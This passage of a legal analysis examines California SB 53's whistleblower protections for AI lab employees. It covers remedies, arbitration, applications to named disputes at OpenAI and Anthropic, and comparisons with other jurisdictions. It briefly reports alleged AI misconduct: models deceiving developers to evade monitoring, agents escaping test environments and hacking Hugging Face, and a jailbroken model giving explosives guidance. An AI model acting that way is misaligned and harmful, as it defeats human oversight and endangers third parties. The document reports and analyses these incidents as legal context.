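The presumption appears in section 98.6 and the Equal Pay Act, but not in section 1102.5. This should make little difference, since section 98.6 covers reports under section 1102.5. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), an analysis of the bill, mentions only section 98.6 and the Equal Pay Act, but National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) describes the law as amending three sections, including 1102.5, to create the presumption.

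The presumption may also help employees less than it appears to. Courtney Jensen, a lobbyist for the California Chamber of Commerce, told legislators that most judges would already treat a dismissal the day after a complaint as retaliation, CalMatters reported. After 60 or 90 days, she said, they tended to look at what else had happened. The presumption should help most when the timing is suspicious but the employee has little other evidence.

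The researcher would be in a stronger position if the email also disclosed a suspected violation. For example, if the company's frontier AI framework required managers to escalate a failed filter and they had not done so, Section 1102.5 would also protect the email, and the researcher could use both laws. The table compares the two situations.

| | Email discloses only a lawful danger | Email also discloses a suspected violation |
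|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof can shift to the company | Yes | Yes |
| 90-day presumption | Probably not | Yes, through section 98.6 |
| Complaint to the Labor Commissioner | Jurisdiction uncertain | Yes |
| Temporary injunction | Yes | Yes |
| Attorney's fees | If the court awards them | If the court awards them |
| Money damages | Disputed | Yes |
| Penalty of up to $10,000, paid to the employee | Doubtful | Yes |

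### Getting the job back

A lawsuit can take years, so a temporary order may be the most valuable remedy. Section 1107.1(h) lets a covered employee who has brought a case ask a superior court for one. The order might return the employee to work or require the company to keep paying them. It would not stop the company from releasing a model.

The test favors the employee. California judges ordinarily weigh an applicant's chance of winning against the harm that an order would cause or prevent. Under SB 53, the court "shall" issue appropriate relief if it finds reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. When deciding whether temporary relief is "just and proper", it must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. This could weigh heavily if the researcher's team has only a dozen members who all know why their colleague left.

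The words "appropriate" and "just and proper" still leave judges some discretion over what to order. The company would probably object to giving a hostile former employee access to unreleased models again. A judge could order it to restore the researcher's salary, benefits and equity vesting without restoring that access. This would protect the researcher financially, but the company would have removed a critic from the project.

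The company cannot suspend the order by appealing. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order that compels someone to act, such as an order to rehire an employee, but section 1107.1(i) makes an exception. Without the exception, an appeal could keep the researcher out of work for most of the case.

If the researcher wins, the court may order the company to pay reasonable attorney's fees. Without this provision, a researcher who won reinstatement but no damages might have to pay a large legal bill out of their salary. The chapter does not give a winning company the right to recover its fees from the researcher.

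### Can the employee recover damages?

Luskin objects that the chapter does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, which are typical remedies in whistleblower law, and expects lawsuits over what employees can recover. LawAI writes that a whistleblower who sues would be entitled to damages. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises employers, tells them that covered employees may pursue damages for any harm. The chapter has no provision that grants damages, and neither LawAI nor Greenberg Traurig cites one.

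The Labor Code's numbering again causes the problem. Kruger noted in *Lawson* that the right to damages for claims under section 1102.5 rests on section 1105. But section 1105, in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1105* (2023), preserves damages only for violations of "this chapter", which means Chapter 5. SB 53's protections are in Chapter 5.1, and the bill has no equivalent section for that chapter.

SB 53 makes its remedies "cumulative" to those available under all other state laws, so an employee can combine an SB 53 injunction with damages, but the damages have to come from another law. Labor Code section 1102.5 provides them if the employee suspected a violation of the law. Otherwise, the best candidate is the court-made claim for dismissal in violation of public policy, which can bring compensation and, in bad cases, punitive damages. SB 53 should make that claim more predictable by declaring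 that companies may not punish employees for the reports it covers.

Luskin finds it unclear whether the provision on cumulative remedies covers court-made claims. The closing provisions, which AGORA reproduces, should remove most of the doubt because they state that the act's duties do not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law".

The researcher could also argue that the chapter implicitly allows damages. It refers to a "civil action" and a "successful action" and contains detailed rules of proof, which would be unusually elaborate for a lawsuit that could produce only a court order. A court reading the act liberally might well agree. The dismissed researcher will therefore very probably be able to recover money by some route. An employee who lost a promotion after reporting a danger that broke no law is in a weaker position, because the court-made doctrine mainly concerns dismissals.

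Damages can be large. The law firm Proskauer summarizes the case of Jason Briley, a deputy fire marshal who complained that city officials had ignored his reports of safety issues. He won $3.5 million for emotional distress, but in 2021 an appeals court called the award "shockingly disproportionate" to the evidence of harm.

For many AI researchers, the biggest loss would be equity. Suppose a researcher earned $300,000 a year and held equity worth $900,000 that was due to vest evenly over three years. After a year out of work, they would have lost $300,000 in salary and $300,000 in equity, and the other $600,000 in equity would not yet have been due to vest. The parties would probably argue about what shares in a private company were worth and how long the researcher would have stayed. An early injunction that kept the equity vesting would avoid much of this argument.

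### A $10,000 penalty

An employer that violates section 1102.5 can owe a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, and since 2024 this money has gone to the employee. Section 98.6 carries a similar penalty. SB 53's whistleblower chapter sets no penalty, so an employee who reported only a danger that broke no law would have to argue that section 98.6's penalty applies.

By contrast, a large frontier developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaching the transparency chapter, but the act does not list retaliation among the breaches that carry this penalty. A company could thus face a penalty 100 times as large for concealing a failed test as for firing the person who reported the failure.

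LawAI calls the $10,000 penalty meagre and concludes that it will not deter large frontier developers. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes. LawAI acknowledges that a lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. The legal costs, the damages and the disclosure of internal messages would each harm the company more than the penalty.

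If a company's framework promised not to retaliate against people who raise safety concerns, dismissing the researcher for the email would breach the framework, and the Attorney General could sue for the larger penalty of up to $1 million. The act does not require this promise, and the risk of the penalty gives companies a reason to put it in a separate policy instead.

### Arbitration and deadlines

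Many American employers make new staff agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Luskin notes that SB 53 permits these agreements, whereas a proposed federal law for AI whistleblowers would void them. California has tried to stop employers from making such agreements a condition of employment, but an injunction prevents the California Labor Commissioner's Office from enforcing that ban against agreements covered by the Federal Arbitration Act, which protects arbitration contracts.

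If the researcher signed an arbitration agreement, an arbitrator would probably decide the case, and neither side could easily appeal. The researcher could probably still ask a court for a temporary injunction, because California law allows one when the arbitrator's award might be ineffective without it. Arbitration is usually private, which some employees prefer. But colleagues might never learn that the company had lost, and the decision would not settle who counts as a covered employee in anyone else's case.

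An arbitration agreement does not stop the Labor Commissioner from investigating. In *Crestwood Behavioral Health, Inc. v. Lacy* (2021), a mental health provider had dismissed Deeveria Lacy, a recovery coach, after she allegedly complained to a co-worker about being assaulted on the job. She filed a retaliation complaint with the Commissioner. The company persuaded a trial court to send her claim to arbitration and halt the state's investigation in the meantime. The California Court of Appeal reversed, holding that the order had impaired the Commissioner's ability to vindicate the public interest. For an employee bound by an arbitration agreement, this is probably the best reason to file with the Commissioner despite the delays.

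SB 53 sets no deadline for a lawsuit, an omission Luskin also criticizes. California's general rules would probably give the researcher three years for a claim based on the statute, two for the court-made claim and one for a penalty. The researcher should therefore act within a year, or within weeks if they want an injunction, because a judge may doubt that a request made months after the dismissal is urgent.

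### How often do employees win?

Employees have usually lost retaliation cases under comparable laws. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined the first three years of whistleblower decisions under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and found that only 3.6% of employees won relief in the initial government investigation. Of those who appealed, 6.5% won before an administrative judge.

Those figures are discouraging because, as Kruger observed, Sarbanes-Oxley divides the burden of proof in nearly the same way as section 1102.6, and therefore as SB 53. Moberly concluded that officials had interpreted Sarbanes-Oxley's protections too strictly and sometimes misapplied them.

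More recent results from California are about as bad. According to CalMatters, the Labor Commissioner's Office decided 237 retaliation claims in 2021, finding for the worker in nine (3.8%) and dismissing the rest for lack of evidence.

Formal decisions understate how many employees get some relief, however, because strong cases often settle. In 2020, the California Labor Commissioner's Office completed 75 investigations into immigration-related threats by employers. It found for the worker in 12, and another 13 settled, so a third ended at least partly in the worker's favor. The office also completed 125 equal-pay investigations that year. It found for the employee in none of them, but 23 settled.

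An AI researcher would probably do better than these averages. Some people give up on their claims while they wait for the Commissioner, and one lawyer told CalMatters that a client had "vanished" after hearing nothing for almost two years. A well-paid researcher can more easily hire a lawyer and go straight to court, and will probably have a long written record of the safety dispute. The company may also settle to keep the researcher's lawyers from reading its internal messages about a dangerous model.

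Moberly's finding about strict interpretation is more worrying for SB 53, because an employee who doesn't meet the chapter's narrow definitions loses a claim under the chapter before the company has to explain the dismissal.

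## Would the law have protected the people in the known disputes?

SB 53 would have done little to protect most of the people in the known disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic. They resigned, warned the public or shared information with outside researchers, and the act protects none of these actions. But some of them had first raised concerns inside their companies, and a claim based on those earlier reports might have succeeded.

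A claim under the whistleblower chapter depends on four questions:

- Was the person a covered employee?
- Did they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the transparency chapter?
- Did the report go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company?
- Did the company punish them because of the report?

All four answers have to be yes, although section 1102.5 can sometimes help when one of the first three is no. The answers below are readings of the law's text, not rulings, and rely on what the people involved and reporters have made public. Evidence inside the companies could change several of them.

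### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager.

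OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company allegedly fired them for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The article also cites Bloomberg's account that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

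On 8 October the three published a four-page letter addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to The Information and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its advanced models and to keep its promise to host outside auditors permanently. They also feared that the company would use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting its access.

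Each gave a separate account of the reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said that OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said that the company had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department never completed her request to remove it.

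ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". According to the article, the letter described his job as "cross-company work" on keeping AI systems monitorable and said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

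OpenAI replied the next day that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company also alleged a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed.

### Why the contacts with METR are not protected

Korbak and Balesni were very probably covered employees, assuming California law governed their employment. One of the four kinds of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, and both men worked on monitoring models and investigating an incident that may have involved such deception. Wang's coverage is a little less certain. As a program manager on a safety team, she could argue that her job was "managing" risk, but whether it was would depend on which programs she ran.

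The recipient of Korbak's disclosures is a much bigger problem, because neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. If OpenAI fired him only for what he told METR, or for how he shared it, he would very probably have no claim under either law.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI reached the same conclusion soon after the news broke, in remarks that Nolan quotes. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations and thought there probably should not be one. But he had no firm opinion on the dismissals, because he did not know what the employees had shared or with whom.

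Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job, which is a good answer to the charge of misconduct. If OpenAI had told him to work with METR and he stayed within his instructions, firing him for it was unfair. But under at-will employment, an unfair firing is still lawful unless some law forbids the reason for it.

Section 1102.5 might protect an employee in a more extreme case, because it covers people who refuse to take part in illegal activity. For example, a manager might order a researcher to give an evaluator false test results, which the company would then publish as evidence that its model is safe. Publishing them could breach SB 53's ban on false statements, so section 1102.5 could protect a researcher who refused. Korbak has described a dispute about how he communicated, not an order to mislead anyone.

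### What they may have told OpenAI itself

The three alleged that OpenAI had punished them either for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The law does not protect working with outside researchers, but it can protect being outspoken about safety if that included a report to a manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation.

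The published accounts include little about what the three reported internally before their dismissal, so the strength of any claim is hard to judge. Their letter suggests two possible subjects, the first being that OpenAI might lose the ability to monitor its most advanced models. A general worry about this would not describe a "specific and substantial danger", but a warning that a particular model could hide what it was doing, and had already broken into other companies' systems, might well do so.

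The other subject is OpenAI's promise to host outside auditors. Breaking it would violate SB 53 only if the promise appeared in the company's frontier AI framework, or if the company made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that honestly announces a plan and later drops it has not necessarily misled anyone.

They might also have reported something about the Hugging Face break-in. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes the incident as outside SB 53, but that description is about what OpenAI had to tell the state, not what an employee could report.

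Later allegations by the state would help show that such a report was reasonable. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. An employee who pointed out these signs to a manager in early July, and explained how the next escape could reach a hospital or a power company, would have had a good claim to protection, even if the manager already knew about them.

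However, OpenAI can contest the allegations in the complaint, and protection depends on the evidence the employee had at the time. The state is also suing under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, so the case will not decide whether OpenAI retaliated against anyone.

### What would decide a claim

If one of the three did send a manager a protected warning, that person's claim would depend on the evidence about why OpenAI fired them.

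Timing could help the employee, because California law presumes retaliation when a dismissal comes within 90 days of a protected report. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, 77 days before news of the dismissals. If the employee reported after that date a suspected violation in how OpenAI handled the incident, the report would fall within the 90-day period.

OpenAI's statement could also help them. The company praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas", which makes it harder to argue that nobody knew they had raised concerns. But the praise does not show that the concerns led to the dismissals, and a company that wanted to punish criticism would be unlikely to praise it in public.

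The differing explanations are weaker evidence than they look. Employers who change their explanation are often hiding the real reason, but three people can break the same information policy in different ways. OpenAI's general statement is consistent with what Korbak and Wang say they heard in private. A court would want to see the policy, the investigation file and any messages in which managers discussed the three.

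The most useful comparison would be with any colleagues who shared similar material with METR. If they kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look doubtful. In Wang's case, the IT department should have a record of her request, and the mail system may show whether she opened the executive's messages after she no longer needed them for recruiting. If she did, OpenAI would have a reason for firing her unrelated to safety.

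Balesni took care to remove sensitive details, which is relevant to whether he broke company policy. That would not make an outside organization a protected recipient, but it could weaken OpenAI's argument that it would have dismissed him regardless of what he had said internally.

The letter of 8 October came after the dismissals, so it can't have caused them. Publishing it earlier would not have been a safe way to raise the concerns either. If the employees had sent it privately to their managers while still working at OpenAI, the law could have protected them, at least for any part that described a specific danger or violation.

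By the time of the dismissals, employees also had safer places to report their concerns. The Attorney General had just subpoenaed OpenAI, and Nolan notes that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, had opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The law would have protected a covered employee who reported a catastrophic danger to either office.

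### The response from Congress

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the dismissals outrageous and wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty House Democrats had written to Sam Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep the company's pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed.

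The members of Congress asked OpenAI for something that California law does not require, at least for conversations with METR, and their letter gives the three no legal claim. Casar may still be right in the ordinary sense of "whistleblower", which people often use for someone who reports a danger to anyone who might act on it.

### Should the law protect conversations with evaluators?

Bullock reasonably doubts that the law should protect employees who disclose information to an outside evaluator. An evaluator is a private organization, and the public has no say in how it handles what it learns. If employees could send it anything without risk, companies would have a strong reason to keep evaluators out, and in most cases the law does not require companies to let any evaluator in. The three researchers feared this loss of access.

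A narrower rule would avoid most of this problem. The law could bar a company from punishing an employee who truthfully answers questions from an independent evaluator the company appointed, as long as the answers concern the subject of the evaluation. The evaluator would still have to keep trade secrets confidential, and the company would still decide whether to invite the evaluator and what the evaluation covered.

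Companies might respond by appointing evaluators less often or defining their work narrowly. That risk seems worth accepting, because an evaluation is of little use if the employees who know most are afraid to speak. Whether the rule would have helped Korbak depends on facts that he and OpenAI dispute or have not disclosed, such as whether he shared anything outside the scope of METR's work.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

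Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned the public about the dangers of AI. Anthropic treats itself as a large frontier developer, so the whistleblower chapter applies to it. But Coxon would have no claim on these facts, whatever his job was and however serious the danger, because the chapter does not protect disclosures to the public and Anthropic did not dismiss him.

A resignation can count as a dismissal if the employer deliberately made the job so intolerable that a reasonable person would have had to leave. Courts apply this standard strictly. Disagreeing with an employer's whole approach to a dangerous technology would not meet it, even if the employee had excellent reasons. The employee would need to show something closer to sustained punishment after a protected report.

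SB 53 could have given someone in Coxon's position an alternative to resigning. A covered employee at Anthropic may report a specific catastrophic danger to the Attorney General and keep working, or report it through the internal channel and receive monthly updates. These routes suit someone who has found a particular problem that the company or the state could fix. They are much less useful to someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, because no manager can correct that and no statute forbids it.

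A former employee's freedom to criticize the company depends mostly on contracts, because SB 53 allows clauses that forbid public disparagement. Anthropic's 2024 decision to stop using these clauses in its standard severance agreements may therefore give its critics more protection than the act does. Confidentiality agreements still protect the company's secrets.

### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI

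Ryan Beiermeister led the OpenAI team that wrote the rules for how people may use the company's products. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired her in early January, after a leave of absence. The company had told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

Before her dismissal, Beiermeister opposed OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She reportedly worried about harm to users and doubted that the company could block child-exploitation material well enough or keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

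The whistleblower chapter would probably not protect these objections, even if they were the real reason. Adult content can do serious harm, but it does not fit any of the three ways a model can cause a catastrophic risk, and the harm would not come from a single incident. It is also unclear whether she was a covered employee. A policy team might write rules on biological weapons as well as erotica, and writing the weapons rules could count as addressing the risk of a critical safety incident.

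Section 1102.5 would be more likely to protect her. Whatever her job, it could cover a warning to her managers that the product would break laws on child exploitation or on sexual material for minors. It would not cover an objection that the feature was merely unwise or bad for users, or complaints to colleagues in general.

The case would then depend on why OpenAI dismissed her. A properly investigated finding of discrimination would be a strong defense, because an employer may dismiss a whistleblower for unrelated misconduct. If the investigation was superficial, or began only after she objected to adult mode, OpenAI would find it harder to meet its burden of proof. Neither side has published enough evidence to show which is closer to the truth.

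### The disputes of 2024

SB 53 was not in force during OpenAI's earlier disputes, so these cases can only show how the act would treat similar ones now.

Daniel Kokotajlo would probably have been a covered employee, but he resigned. OpenAI threatened his equity because he would not sign its exit agreement, not because he had reported a danger. The act would have stopped the company from using that agreement to block a protected report to the Attorney General. It would not have protected his freedom to criticize OpenAI in public, which he most wanted to keep. He could plausibly have argued that an agreement with no exception for protected reports was illegal and that section 1102.5 protected his refusal to sign it, but that argument is untested.

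Leopold Aschenbrenner has the strongest case of anyone in these disputes, if his account is accurate. He worked on controlling advanced AI, and his memo warned about the theft of model weights, so he was very probably a covered employee. He gave the memo to members of OpenAI's leadership, who would count as people with authority over him. It is less certain that the board members he later sent it to would also count.

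Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the interview adds two details that would help Aschenbrenner prove retaliation. By Aschenbrenner's account, HR called his concern about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive when it warned him about the memo. Before dismissing him, the company also questioned him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty.

OpenAI would answer that it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. Sharing a document with outside researchers is unprotected, as it was for the three researchers in 2026. But Aschenbrenner says the company told him that it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of the memo. If he could prove that, OpenAI would find it very hard to show that it would have dismissed him for the leak alone.

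His main difficulty would be that the memo was about weak security, which is not automatically a catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that its models at the time were not capable enough for their theft to endanger more than 50 people. That argument would be weaker today because models are far more capable and because a large frontier developer's framework must address the security of unreleased weights. An employee who finds that the company has ignored its own security rules can report a violation without predicting any deaths.

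*OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, an article in The Decoder, names the colleague fired with Aschenbrenner as Pavel Izmailov. The only reason it gives for the firings is an alleged leak, and the act would not protect a leak to an outsider.

The act would not have protected any of the thirteen Right to Warn signatories for publishing their letter. Their concerns were also mostly too broad for the act to cover. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* quotes their list of risks, which runs from entrenched inequality and misinformation to loss of control over AI systems. Only the last resembles a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and the letter did not identify a particular model or plan.

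Federal labor law might have given the signatories who still worked at AI companies some protection for the letter's complaints about confidentiality agreements and retaliation, because these are working conditions. But it would not have covered managers, and it would have given the letter's warning about AI less protection.

The anonymous whistleblowers who reported OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not need SB 53 for protection. They told a federal agency about suspected violations of securities law, and section 1102.5 protects employees who do that, whatever their job.

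### Which disputes the law reaches

The table sets out the likely answers for each case, treating the 2024 disputes as if the act had already been in force.

| Person | Covered employee? | Protected subject? | Protected recipient? | Punished for the report? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and Balesni | Very probably | Depends on what they reported inside OpenAI | Managers, but not METR or other outsiders | Disputed | No claim over outside contacts alone; possible claim over an internal report |
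| Wang | Probably | Depends on what she reported inside OpenAI | Managers | Disputed | Possible claim over an internal report |
| Coxon | Depends on his duties | Depends on how specific the danger was | No, for a public warning | No, he resigned | No claim |
| Beiermeister | Unclear | Not a catastrophic risk; possibly a suspected violation of other laws | Managers | Disputed | Probably no claim under the whistleblower chapter; possible claim under section 1102.5 |
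| Kokotajlo | Probably | No specific report at issue | No, for public criticism | Threatened with loss of equity for refusing to sign | Free to report to officials; public criticism not protected |
| Aschenbrenner | Very probably | Arguably | Executives; individual directors uncertain | Yes, by his account | Strongest claim under the whistleblower chapter |
| Right to Warn signatories | Varies | Mostly too general | No | Not at issue | No protection for the public letter |
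| SEC whistleblowers | Not required under section 1102.5 | Yes, suspected securities violations | Yes | Not at issue | Protected under section 1102.5 |

The law works best for an employee with safety duties who is fired for sending a manager or the state a specific warning. Aschenbrenner's memo is the closest example. The law also protects employees in other jobs who tell a supervisor or a government agency that they suspect a violation of law.

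SB 53 does not cover disputes where the employee mainly objects to the company's general direction, or serious harms that are neither catastrophic nor illegal. It also does not protect employees who go to the public or to independent experts, even experts the company has invited in. If an employee sends a warning to a manager and a copy to an outside researcher, the law protects only the message to the manager, and the company will naturally say that it objected only to the copy.

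These cases may make the law look less useful than it is. Most became known because someone spoke in public, which the act does not protect. An employee who reported a danger to the Attorney General and kept their job would probably never appear in a newspaper. The Attorney General's annual reports may eventually show whether there are any such employees.

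## How does the law compare with others, and could federal law displace it?

SB 53 protects fewer people and covers fewer kinds of danger than New York's general whistleblower law or the main whistleblower bill before Congress. Unlike either, it requires an anonymous internal reporting channel and regular updates. No federal law has displaced SB 53 so far, but several proposals would override its transparency chapter. That would also affect employees, because many of the violations they can now report are breaches of that chapter.

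### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, including a bank or hospital that uses AI. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), they could report:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI
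- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security

Under the federal bill, a danger does not need a minimum number of victims to be reportable. Gantt gives the example of AI models that lead users to form emotional attachments and contribute to psychotic episodes. This would probably not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but an employee could report it under the federal bill as a danger to public health. The bill's provision on security lapses would also help someone like Leopold Aschenbrenner, who would not have to show that the theft of OpenAI's model weights could endanger more than 50 people.

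The bill has two weaknesses. First, it does not cover violations of state law, so an employee who reported that a company had ignored its SB 53 framework would also have to show a danger or a federal violation to be protected. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) recommended protecting reports that a company had broken its public commitments, which the bill does not do. Second, the bill protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, but not reports of the danger itself, so a company could argue that the first person to raise a problem has no failure to report yet. A court might well reject that argument, but Congress could easily fix the wording.

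Employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act. They could also report to any member of Congress, though SB 53 may not protect those reports. Neither law protects reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. Employees who won would get their jobs back, with double back pay, interest, damages and legal costs.

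The right to go to court matters because the department can be slow. It took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett, according to Wilson and colleagues. However, the federal bill borrows the aviation procedure, which gives people only 90 days to complain. An employee who misses that deadline could lose the claim, even though the bill's own time limits for lawsuits run for years.

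Grassley's bill was still before the Senate's labor committee in July 2026, according to the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page on PolicySoup, a bill-tracking site. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. The original bill already covered contractors, although they credited the amendment with adding them. If neither version becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the proposal.

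### New York and Illinois

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects employees in every industry who report an activity that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. Since 2022, it has also protected former employees and individual independent contractors.

An employee can report to a supervisor or to a public body, including a member of Congress. Unlike SB 53, this law requires the employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent and serious danger. An employee who wins can recover lost pay and, if the employer acted maliciously, punitive damages.

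The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, has no whistleblower section. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, lawmakers amended it in early 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, employees will be able to report breaches of the act under section 740 of New York's Labor Law, much as Californians can report breaches of SB 53 under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code.

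Illinois has both kinds of law. Its legislature passed SB 315, on frontier AI, in May 2026, and by July Arnold and Llerena treated it as existing law. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal proposals from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes SB 315's whistleblower protections as similar to California's. They include a notice of rights and an anonymous internal process for covered employees.

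Illinois's general whistleblower law is broader than SB 53 in one important respect. LawAI explains that it protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues overlook Illinois when they write that most state laws, "except New York", protect only reports of violations.

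*AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, a 2026 Bloomberg Government article by two whistleblower lawyers, calls California's law the "high-water mark" among the states. The law does lead on its internal reporting channel, and perhaps on its ban on contracts that silence workers. But a contractor in New York or a sales employee in Chicago has better protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law than someone doing the same job in San Francisco.

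### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires each member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended this protection to people who report breaches of that act.

The directive covers contractors, former workers, job applicants, shareholders, and people who work for suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. If the whistleblower then suffers harm at work, courts presume the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to justify its action.

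Under the EU's whistleblower directive, a report must generally concern a breach of the law, which includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including serious risks to public safety. Releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards may therefore be lawful in California but can be a breach in the EU.

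The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can use it to send documents anonymously in any official EU language, read updates and answer the office's questions.

Of the laws compared here, only the EU Whistleblower Directive protects some warnings to the public. A whistleblower may go public if the authorities have not acted in time, or immediately if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. But the directive works through the employment laws of the member states. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the EU's AI Office but probably can't rely on the directive to stop an American employer from firing them.

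### One contractor under each law

LawAI gives an example of a model that, with a little jailbreaking, provides extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. Suppose a red-teamer working as an independent contractor discovers this and tells a manager, who decides to release the model anyway. No US law or company framework forbids the release. The red-teamer warns the state attorney general, and the company ends the contract.

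In California, the red-teamer would have no claim under SB 53, because it does not cover contractors. An employee would probably have no claim either, because SB 53's list of weapons does not include conventional explosives, even those that could kill many people. Section 1102.5 would not help because the report did not concern a suspected violation of law.

In New York, section 740 would probably protect the same report, because it covers individual contractors and this kind of danger, and the red-teamer told a manager first. In Illinois, the general law would cover the danger, but the red-teamer would have to show that they qualified as an employee. In the EU, the red-teamer would have to argue that the company had failed to address a systemic risk.

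The federal bill would also protect the report, since the manager's decision to release the model could count as a failure to respond to the danger. If the company paid the red-teamer $10,000 a month and the dispute lasted nine months, double back pay would be $180,000 before interest. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work. If the company paid a testing firm that employed the red-teamer, the bill would probably apply only to the testing firm.

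Another large practical difference is that the federal bill would let the red-teamer go to court despite having signed an arbitration agreement. The Federal Arbitration Act makes it hard for California to offer the same right.

| | People covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedies | Contracts and arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's whistleblower chapter | Covered employees | Dangers from catastrophic risks; breaches of the transparency chapter | California Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, some colleagues | Injunction and attorney's fees; damages disputed | Bans contracts that prevent protected reports; allows arbitration agreements |
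| Federal bill (not enacted) | Employees and contractors, current and former | AI security lapses; violations of federal law; failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, colleagues who can act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs | Contracts cannot waive rights; no forced arbitration |
| New York's general law (the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section) | Employees and individual contractors, current and former | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors and public bodies, including Congress | Reinstatement, lost pay, fees, sometimes punitive damages | No express ban on silencing contracts or forced arbitration |
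| Illinois's general law (SB 315 adds protections for covered employees at frontier developers) | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Government agencies and superiors | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, fees | Restricts silencing policies; does not void arbitration agreements |
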